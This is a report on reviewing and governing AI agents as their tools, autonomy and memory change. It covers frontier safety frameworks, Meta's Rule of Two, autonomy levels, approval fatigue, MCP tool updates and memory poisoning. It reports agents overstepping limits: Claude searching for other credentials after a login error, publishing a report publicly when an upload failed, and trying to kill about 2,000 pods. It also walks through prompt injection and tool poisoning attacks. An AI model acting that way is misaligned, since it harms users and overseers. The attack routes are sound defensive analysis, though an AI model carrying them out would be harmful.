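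- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the earlier reports are then "no longer reasonably applicable";
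- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

The framework extends to agents, internal use and changed deployment conditions. A new planner could qualify as an agentic system if it made the agent much more capable, while a new email tool would more likely qualify as a significant new feature.

A covered deployment goes through automated tests, and OpenAI collects the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then decides whether the system has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group also makes the final decision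 when it is unclear whether the framework applies.

Some of the thresholds refer directly to scaffolding. "High" capability can amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability can open new ones. A model can reach the Critical level in biology if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar condition for hacking, where Astra meets the Critical level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Evaluators therefore need to test a model with its tools attached to determine whether it meets such a threshold.

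The framework has two large gaps when applied to ordinary agents. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An assistant that emailed a client list to the wrong company would cause far less harm than that. The three areas it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also leaves "significant" undefined. Models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, but it gives no similar default for scaffolding.

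Critics have questioned how much the framework commits OpenAI to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance required. This matters here because triggering a review helps only if the review applies an adequate standard.

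### What the EU Code adds

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The legal framework sets a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

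For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI undertakes to update its Model Report, the document in which a developer records its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting a model's risks. One of its examples, which bears on scaffolding, is a change in the model's use, or in its integrations into OpenAI's systems, that materially increases risk. Others are further training that changes the model's capabilities and a serious incident. OpenAI would complete a new risk assessment before updating the report.

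A new tool connection requires an updated report only if it raises the risk enough to undermine the earlier justification. This test is sensible, but the company applying it also wants to ship the tool.

OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exemption for unchanged capabilities is poorly suited to scaffolding, because a change such as permission to send email may greatly increase the harm a model can do without changing its capabilities. OpenAI would still have to update the report after a material increase in risk, but if everyone had missed the increase, the regular check might not catch it either.

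Between full assessments, OpenAI may run what it calls light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has changed. These would suit many scaffolding updates, but OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

### OpenAI's changes after the July incident

On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI announced stricter controls, including an unusually clear rule about when scaffolding matters. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It extended the requirement to every Astra run with tools, whatever the purpose.

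The trigger here is a combination of model and scaffolding, so neither connecting a weak model to a shell nor running Astra as a plain text generator sets it off. This is easier to apply than a phrase like "significant new features" because an engineer can check both conditions in a minute. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the runs being monitored.

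OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and take more account of the environments where models operate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's announcement was milder, describing a broader approach that builds on the current one. No third version appears to have come out yet, so the April 2025 triggers remain in place.

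On September 29 OpenAI published guidelines for training models with reinforcement learning, which called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI said the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, where most scaffolding updates happen.

The November review process covers deployment, including Codex on a customer's computer. But a Codex update that adds tools after launch stays within the external stage, so it would not trigger a new review. OpenAI's comparison of protections with access would cover the update only if the company repeats the comparison whenever access widens.

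### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's approach resembles a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from numbered claims about particular models, including Mythos 5, and describes a review before internal deployment. Some claims concern the model itself, such as that it is unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others depend on the model's surroundings, such as the claim that certain kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use are likely to be mitigated. Anthropic's blocking measures include sandboxes and classifiers that stop actions, so an update that loosened a sandbox would weaken that claim even if the model stayed the same.

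How firmly Anthropic has bound itself is in dispute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a list of criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei has replied at length and contested parts of the list. If Calvin is right on this point, Anthropic could give new tools to an agent used by its own staff without triggering any duty under that framework, though its voluntary review might still apply.

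### Finding the results that a change invalidates

These rules share a useful idea. A company approves a deployment for stated reasons, and a later change matters when it removes one of them. OpenAI goes some way toward making this practical in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it undertakes to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. A developer could do the same for an agent as follows:

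1. Record the configuration that was tested: the model, planner, memory, tools, permissions, maximum run length and number of agents.
2. Next to each test result or safety claim, note which of those items it depends on.
3. When an item changes, find the results that depend on it and rerun those tests in the new configuration.
4. If no existing test covers the new condition, or if a safeguard no longer works as described, treat the change as a release and review the whole agent.

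The record should be more detailed than a typical product description. Under "memory", for instance, it should state how the harness compacts long runs and whether it keeps the model's earlier reasoning. Together, these made a large difference to Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, though few people would consider either a new feature.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows why safeguards belong in the record alongside test scores. One claim it lists that could support the safety of a misaligned model is that the system's architecture denies the model the output channels, or the means to persist for long enough, to cause harm. That can be a good argument for an agent with no network access and no memory, but it fails once someone adds them, however well the model behaved in testing.

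Suppose a company has tested an office assistant. It is a single agent that reads one mailbox and drafts replies. It has no web access, cannot send anything, stops after 30 minutes and keeps nothing from one session to the next. The company found that it follows instructions reliably and resists instructions hidden in emails. It also tested the model for dangerous capabilities with a strong general-purpose scaffold. Here is how the procedure would treat five changes to the assistant:

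| Change | Evidence in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Instruction-following | Rerun the automated tests; ship as an ordinary update if they pass |
| Runs of eight hours | Instruction-following; capability results from shorter runs | Write long-run tests and review as a release |
| Read-only web search | Resistance to hidden instructions; the claim that no data leaves | Rerun the attack tests with web pages; full review if the model is highly capable at hacking |
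| Sending email | The claim that the assistant cannot affect anyone outside | Review as a release |
| Memory across sessions | Every result that assumed a clean start | Write tests that span several sessions and review as a release |

Most changes to a prompt's wording are harmless, and a company that reviewed all of them would soon stop taking its reviews seriously. Rewording is riskier when the prompt contains a safety rule, such as an instruction never to quote from a confidential folder. If an edit affects that rule, the company should test whether the system still follows it. Preferably, the company should also move the rule out of the prompt and into the system's permissions, which apply however the model interprets the prompt.

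Extending an agent's time limit from 30 minutes to eight hours may take one line of code, but it gives the agent far more chances to go wrong. If the agent takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps on average, and steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of including at least one. A run of 5,000 steps has about a 39% chance. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake can lead to others, so a company cannot simply scale up its results from shorter tests. Those tests may also never have filled the context window, in which case nobody has seen whether the agent still follows its instructions after compaction.

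OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a related ability, long-range autonomy, as a research category. This is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The category does not yet have its own threshold, so a company following the framework would have to decide for itself how long a run must be to require another review.

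Read-only search introduces new risks, even though it looks like the safest addition because the assistant still can't change anything. Any web page the assistant reads could contain a prompt injection, and the company has tested only emails. Read-only access also doesn't prevent the assistant from disclosing information. A query that contains a client's name and the details of a dispute reveals both to the search provider.

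The precautions a scaffolding change needs depend heavily on the model. For an assistant built on a modest model, new attack tests and a limit on what queries may contain would probably be enough. For a model that can find unknown security flaws, any path to the internet is a serious risk. After the July incident, OpenAI decided that the responsible course was to train its frontier models without any live internet access.

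The old review relied on the assistant having no way to act outside the company, which is no longer true once it can send email. A hidden instruction that would once have spoiled a draft can now make the assistant send a file to a stranger, and nobody can recall it. The company may still reuse its capability results, because the model is unchanged and its tests may already have included similar tools. But it needs new evidence about every step between a bad output and a sent message. If the user must approve each email, the assistant still can't act outside the company on its own, but that protection depends on whether people read what they approve.

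All the company's tests began with an assistant that had no memory of earlier sessions. Once it can remember across sessions, what it does on Thursday may depend on an email it read on Monday, including an instruction someone planted there. A test confined to one session cannot detect this. The company would have to plant false or malicious material in one session and look for its effects in later ones, with unrelated work in between.

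Search and email might each pass a limited check on their own, so the company could miss the danger of combining them. It should therefore compare each update with the last configuration it reviewed in full, rather than with the previous version, because twenty small changes can add up to an agent that nobody has tested. A full retest at fixed intervals would also catch interactions missing from the record, provided the company runs it even when the model hasn't changed.

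The procedure depends on judgement about which results rely on which parts, and a product team with a launch date has a reason to find that nothing important has changed. Someone outside the team should settle doubtful cases, as the Safety Advisory Group does at OpenAI. The same applies to internal agents, because a developer's staff often use more capable models with fewer restrictions, and an internal launch can do harm outside the company, as happened in the July incident.

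### What outsiders can check

A published record of the tested configuration would let customers and researchers see whether a review still applied to the current product, but they rarely have one. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents, covering how the agents are designed and how their makers test them. Eight of the fields were about safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%) had no public information.

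A company that leaves a field blank may have run the test and kept the result private, but outsiders can't see a result either way. For the 26 agents without their own system card, a customer who learns that the product has gained memory or a longer time limit has no published review of the agent to compare it with. Even a good card can't describe the tools that a customer adds later over MCP.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5-Codex model, is a more useful document because it separates protections in the model, such as training to resist prompt injection, from protections in the product, such as the sandbox and configurable network access. Readers can see that OpenAI's case for the agent's safety depends partly on the sandbox. If a later update weakened the sandbox, they would know that the published review no longer fully applied, even though the model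 was the same.

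## Deciding which tools and how much autonomy to expose

Reviewers can find out how an agent behaves with a given set of tools, but someone still has to decide which tools to give it and how much it may do alone. The choice does not follow from the model alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, so users' habits and product changes probably mattered as well.

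### What to check before exposing a tool

The simplest test is whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of a code project). The agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because version control lets people review the edits, but it checks commands that could permanently delete something.

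Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and Claude classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude had limited context. If it is about right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action with very little interruption to other work.

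How far an action's damage can spread, which engineers call its blast radius, depends on what else the action touches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The same command aimed at one test job would do little harm. A developer can limit the spread by giving the agent an account that can access only one project, or by capping how many records one command may change.

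An agent can usually read whatever its login can read, which is often more than the task needs. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The developer should therefore consider what the agent could reach with its own login and any other credentials it might find. They should also consider whose data it is, because a shared mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

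Untrusted content is anything an attacker could have written. An agent that reads only its owner's files is hard to attack with a prompt injection, while one that reads incoming email takes in text from anyone who knows the address. An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads along with the rest of the description. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on a harness built around permissions, calls this tool poisoning.

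Many tools can send information out, including some that seem meant for other purposes. When Claude's upload of a report to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude published the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Search queries and the addresses of web requests can also contain private data. The destination often matters more than the tool, since the same upload command can send code to a private project or a public one.

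The time limit should reflect how soon a person would notice a problem. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user is often still there when the agent stops. Overnight, the agent might go unchecked for eight hours, and one that can send ten emails a minute could send 4,800 in that time.

If an agent may start five subagents, each of those may start five more, and each of those another five, one request can produce 155 subagents. Limiting how many subagents each agent may start is therefore of little use without also limiting the number of generations.

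These checks take tools one at a time, whereas Meta's rule deals with a dangerous combination of them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, writing as simonw (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

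- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context window partway through, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, either through a person's approval or another reliable check.

The rule prevents an attack by removing one of the steps it depends on. Suppose a spam email tells an assistant to forward the private contents of the inbox to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send mail to a stranger (C). Removing any one of these stops the theft, even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

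Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant has A and C, and works in a sandboxed browser that is not logged in to anything. An internal coding agent has B and C, and a filter admits data based on its author. An agent can also change pairs during a session. For example, it might search the internet, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

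The rule addresses the worst effects of prompt injection, and Meta does not claim that following it makes an agent safe. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, so the coding agent could still delete a live database with no attacker involved. Willison also objected, in *New prompt injection papers*, that combining A and C can cause harm even without private data. For example, an attacker could leave a comment that makes an agent post a scam on the public website it maintains.

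Property C is also very broad, since saving a file and wiring money both change state. The rule sets no limit on how long an agent runs. It also assumes that a new session starts clean, which may not be true of an agent with persistent memory.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user's role. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and they keep this separate from what its tools let it do. For example, an agent that does sums in the background all day, unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy but very little power.

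Their example is a single agent that keeps the same model and tools throughout and helps a user study the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the work and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the work, and can take over at any time |
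| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Supplies passwords, and approves or rejects actions |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

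The names can mislead because scales use "consultant" differently. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, includes an older one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. Staufer and colleagues also used the levels, including only agents at Level 2 or above in the AI Agent Index.

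Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence of how it interacts with users. The body would run its own tests, then certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate with its current model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quick after a minor change.

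To find an agent's level of autonomy, a tester would first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it failed, a helper would approve or reject its actions, then offer advice, and keep adding help until it passed. The least help the agent needs to pass indicates its level. This is a questionable test of safety because an agent that needs help may not ask for it. A poor agent that sends wrong emails without asking anyone might still be rated as having little autonomy.

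The levels also don't account for the consequences of an agent's actions. A Level 5 agent that files newsletters is less worrying than a Level 2 agent with access to a bank account. Feng and colleagues deliberately define autonomy independently of an agent's tools and environment, so a company that uses their scale has to assess those separately.

### An email assistant under both schemes

Take the office assistant again, which reads one mailbox and drafts replies, and suppose that its maker adds abilities one at a time.

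| What the assistant does | Properties under the Rule of Two | Level of autonomy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises new mail when the user asks | A and B | 1 | None |
| Drafts replies, which the user edits and sends | A and B | 2 | The user decides whether to send |
| Sends replies itself | A, B and C | 4 if it asks first, 5 if it never does | Before each message, unless the maker removes A, B or C |
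| Sends replies every night on a schedule | A, B and C | 5 | Nobody is there to give it |

Meta's rule lets an assistant read email without approval, even though any email could contain an attack, because a hijacked assistant could only write a bad summary. Saving a draft changes the mailbox slightly, but Meta still counts the assistant as having only A and B if a person checks each draft before it is sent.

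Approval becomes necessary when the assistant sends mail, because it then has all three properties. The maker could avoid approval prompts by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, though a trusted colleague may forward an attacker's text. Removing access to private data would defeat the purpose of an email assistant. Letting it send only to trusted recipients is probably the best of Meta's options for an office, since much of the mail there goes to the same few people.

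The schedule adds no new property under Meta's rule, but it removes the person who was supposed to approve the assistant's actions. Meta concedes that the rule fits background processes badly and says it is looking into oversight agents that could approve actions instead. It would be simpler to let the assistant read and draft overnight and hold everything until morning. The assistant could still send a fixed acknowledgement, since a message with no text from the model would contain nothing private to steal.

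Feng and colleagues' scale captures the change that the Rule of Two misses, because the user goes from approver to observer. But an assistant that prepares a nightly summary for its owner and sends nothing is also at Level 5, so only the Rule of Two distinguishes it from the assistant that emails strangers.

Requiring approval for every action would produce too many prompts. Suppose the assistant handles 50 emails a day, and for each it opens the message, searches older mail, writes a draft and sends it. The user would get 200 prompts a day and, at ten seconds each, spend over half an hour approving them. The night run would stop at its first email. The 50 prompts that matter, those for sending, would also look much like the other 150.

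### Approval fatigue

People may stop reading permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of them. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is not alarming unless people are also approving the dangerous ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

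Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands the classifier missed, and neither caught the other 110, so having a tired reviewer check the commands it allowed would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

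The classifier does worse on less obvious cases. An earlier test by Anthropic used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" code, for instance, does not authorise overwriting its history.

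Users often turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run any shell command, or rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks rarely.

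Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. Anthropic found in February that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced group also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data do not show whether the extra interruptions came when they were needed.

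A sensible policy would require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that reach people outside the organisation, and use permissions to control the rest. OpenAI tells organisations that such controls must keep working "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". A blocked network connection meets that standard no matter how many requests the agent makes.

### Limits on planners and subagents

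Approving a plan may be a better use of a user's attention than approving its individual steps. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not prove that they would spot a dangerous one, since they may reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

Approving a plan protects users only if the harness holds the agent to it. A planner can revise its steps after each result, which helps when a file is missing, but a revision could also add an upload to an outside server that the user hasn't approved. The harness could record the tools, folders and recipients that the approved plan needs, and ask for approval again only if a revision goes beyond them.

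The planner's freedom also depends on the level of autonomy. At Level 3 the user can have the plan changed before work starts, while at Level 4 the agent shows the plan only for information. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators look more closely at long-term planning in Level 4 and 5 agents, and at how Level 2 and 3 agents decide when to ask the user.

When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the subagent does can look as if a person had asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the agent hands it over, while there is still a user request to compare it with, and can block it. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read hijacked it, but this second check only attaches a warning to the results.

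A group of subagents can also get around the Rule of Two. Suppose one reads web pages, another reads the mailbox and a third sends messages. None of them has all three properties, but if they pass text to one another, an instruction on a web page can still lead to a stolen email, so the rule has to apply to the whole group. For the same reason, a subagent should have no tool that its parent lacks, and all of them should share one budget for time and spending. Otherwise an agent that has reached its own limit could keep going by delegating.

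Feng and colleagues count another AI as a possible "user", so an agent can act as the approver at Level 4. That may be reasonable if the approver runs separately and sees different information. If the approver is another copy of the same model reading the same malicious page, its approval adds little.

### Tools that change after approval

Tools that arrive over MCP make these decisions harder to keep up to date, because somebody else may maintain them. The harness fetches a list from a server that describes each tool and the inputs it takes, and the model chooses a tool from those descriptions.

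The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification says that applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. A person should also always be able to refuse a call. In the specification, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application can comply without ever asking the user for confirmation.

Suppose a company approves a calendar connector that can only read appointments, and a month later the connector's maker adds a tool that sends invitations. The assistant can now contact outsiders, so it has gone from two of the properties in the Rule of Two to all three, even though the company changed nothing. A new description for an existing tool can also matter, because tool poisoning happens in tool descriptions.

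Under the standard, a server can send a notice when its list changes, but not every harness will receive it. These notices require a connection that stays open, which many clients and servers have trouble supporting, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. In the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a harness gets the notices only if it subscribes to them. Servers must now also specify how long each list counts as fresh, so a harness that doesn't subscribe can tell when to request it again.

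The revision also makes it more likely that the reviewer and the user see the same tools, because a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next. Servers should also return the tools in a consistent order. The stated reason is to make caching easier, but a consistent order also makes two versions of a list easier to compare.

A company could save the tool list it approved and have the harness compare each new list against it. A tool that is new or has a new description would stay unavailable until somebody reviewed it. This would not catch a server that changes what its tools do but keeps their descriptions the same. For a connector with access to private data, the company may want to run a fixed version on its own machines or restrict where the connector can send data.

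Meta suggests that tools could declare which of A, B and C they involve, so that a harness could check whether a call would complete the set. This would help when a connector's maker is honest, but the maker of a malicious connector could write a false declaration.

### Access by user group

A company can also expose a function only to some people. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its model at the Critical level for hacking, to selected testers.

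The skills needed to break into a hospital's network can also be used to find its flaws so that the hospital can fix them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that models with such skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Developers can try to favour defenders by offering the full functions only to selected users, since offering them to everyone would also help attackers and withholding them from everyone would give up the defensive benefit. This puts users who are not selected at some disadvantage.

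Selecting who gets access protects better against malicious customers than against misbehaving agents. A trusted tester's agent can still read a malicious page or go beyond its task, as OpenAI's own agents did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI therefore also restricted Astra's network and tool access. Its monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts a dangerous run. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to outside testing partners for their riskier work.

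An ordinary company could do something similar with the email assistant. Every employee might get summaries and drafts, and a trained support team might also get automatic sending from an account with no access to personnel files. Permissions should depend on the task as well as the person, so that a manager's assistant does not automatically get access to everything the manager can open.

### The case against full autonomy

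Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should not offer anybody a fully autonomous agent, meaning one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They rank agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At intermediate levels, the model chooses tools and decides when to continue, and at the highest level it creates and runs new code.

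Mitchell and colleagues see benefits in partly autonomous agents but no clear benefit in full autonomy. They argue that at lower levels of autonomy, the developer decides which code the agent can use and so can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. A fully autonomous agent, which writes its own code without limits, can cause a breach the developer never anticipated or override the controls meant to stop it. Steps that look safe separately can also combine into something harmful.

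In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error.

Feng and colleagues think careful work on Level 5 agents may be justified in closed environments, where the agents' actions cannot affect the outside world. They add that human involvement can make the result worse if the material is too complex for the person to follow. Their view conflicts with that of Mitchell and colleagues less than it seems to, because a sandboxed agent is still under constraints set in advance. Claude Code, for example, writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' ranking, but with a working sandbox it falls outside their definition of full autonomy.

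Mitchell and colleagues also discuss people who want full autonomy for its own sake. Some hope it would help explain human intelligence or offset human error, and others expect any artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over such a system too.

The figures on approval fatigue are a harder objection to answer. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, keeping a person involved may achieve little. But the people who caught the false alarm in 1980 could compare it with other warning systems, while Anthropic's testers had only a line of text and a button. The study shows that one form of human control is weak, but it doesn't show that all forms are.

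Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they sorted published claims about the benefits and risks of agents and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their conclusion is most convincing for agents that can take irreversible actions outside a sandbox, where a single failure may be unacceptable and nobody can wait for better statistics. A company can control such actions without having someone approve each step. For example, it can withhold the payment system's password from an agent, which can then work unattended but cannot move money.

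## Persistent memory after release

An agent's memory changes as people use it. An office assistant may therefore behave differently in June from the version its maker tested in January, even if no one has changed its model, tools or permissions.

### How an agent writes and reads memory

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier examples now has persistent memory. When a session ends, the harness prompts a model to pick out anything from the conversation that may be useful later. The model might write three notes: the user likes short replies, a client called Harlow pays within 30 days, and the board meets on the 14th. The harness saves them in a file or database. When the user next asks about Harlow, the harness searches the notes and adds the one about payment to the model's input. A background process may later merge notes, correct them or drop those that look out of date.

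*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, expresses the cycle in two formulas:

- **Writing:** Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). The memory after session t is the previous memory, updated with the record of what the agent did and saw in that session (τₜ).
- **Reading:** cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ). The text that the harness retrieves for session t depends on the memory left by the previous session and on the new task (xₜ).

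Memory starts empty (M₀ = ∅). Each memory state builds on the one before, so an entry from session 1 can still affect session 50.

Context compaction works within a single run, but it can affect what reaches persistent memory. If the harness writes its memory notes from a compacted history, the notes will lack anything the summary left out.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced memory

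OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of its free and Plus users, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and extended it to all Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users by that September. ChatGPT kept a list of separate items and mostly added to it on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past conversations without waiting for a request. A more capable version followed in 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process changes a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore to the past tense once the trip is over. Notes become outdated less often this way, but more of the decisions about what to keep are now automated.

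Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary may omit some things. They can also turn memory off or open a temporary chat that doesn't add to it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. To delete something completely, users have to remove both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. An option called "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

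Anthropic launched memory for Claude's Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025 and incognito chats for everyone (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* called memory fully optional. The feature reached all users in March 2026. It had one setting for searching old chats and another for building a summary from them, and both were on by default, according to a Syracuse University guide. When Claude searches old chats, Anthropic shows the search to the user as a tool call. Customers could also download their memories and move them to other chatbots, according to VentureBeat. A false entry could therefore follow a user from one product to another.

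*Anthropic’s Claude AI can now automatically ‘remember’ past chats* reports that Google launched memory across chats before Anthropic did and that Google offers a private chat mode. The article also mentions a New York Times report that linked ChatGPT's cross-chat memory to an increase in "delusional" conversations. This link does not establish that memory caused the increase, but tests of single conversations would be unlikely to reveal this kind of behaviour.

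### Why the tested agent and the agent in use diverge

A tester who starts every session from a clean state is testing the agent with its initial memory, M₀. If two offices install the same version on the same day, their agents will still have the same version number after 50 sessions but different memories, and nobody will have tested the agent with either memory.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that the usual safety reasoning, which covers one task at a time, does not hold for agents with memory. For an agent without memory, it may be enough that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. When an agent has memory, a stored preference can fill in the details of a tool call, and an old summary can override newer evidence because the harness retrieves it more readily.

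Changes after release can also be improvements. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a machine-learning result. One of its subagents stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which left a machine idle. The agent then added a rule against this to the instructions for every later subagent. This changed the system's behaviour without changing the model, and a reviewer on the first day could not have tested the rule.

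Memory also outlasts software updates. A new model may read notes that an older one wrote and interpret them differently. A company cannot test every user's memory with every new version, so it has to test how the agent writes and uses notes and then sample the results.

### False and hostile entries

A false entry may come from an honest mistake, such as a misread date. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes the false entry deliberately, often through a prompt injection. The entry may not have any effect until long after the attack.

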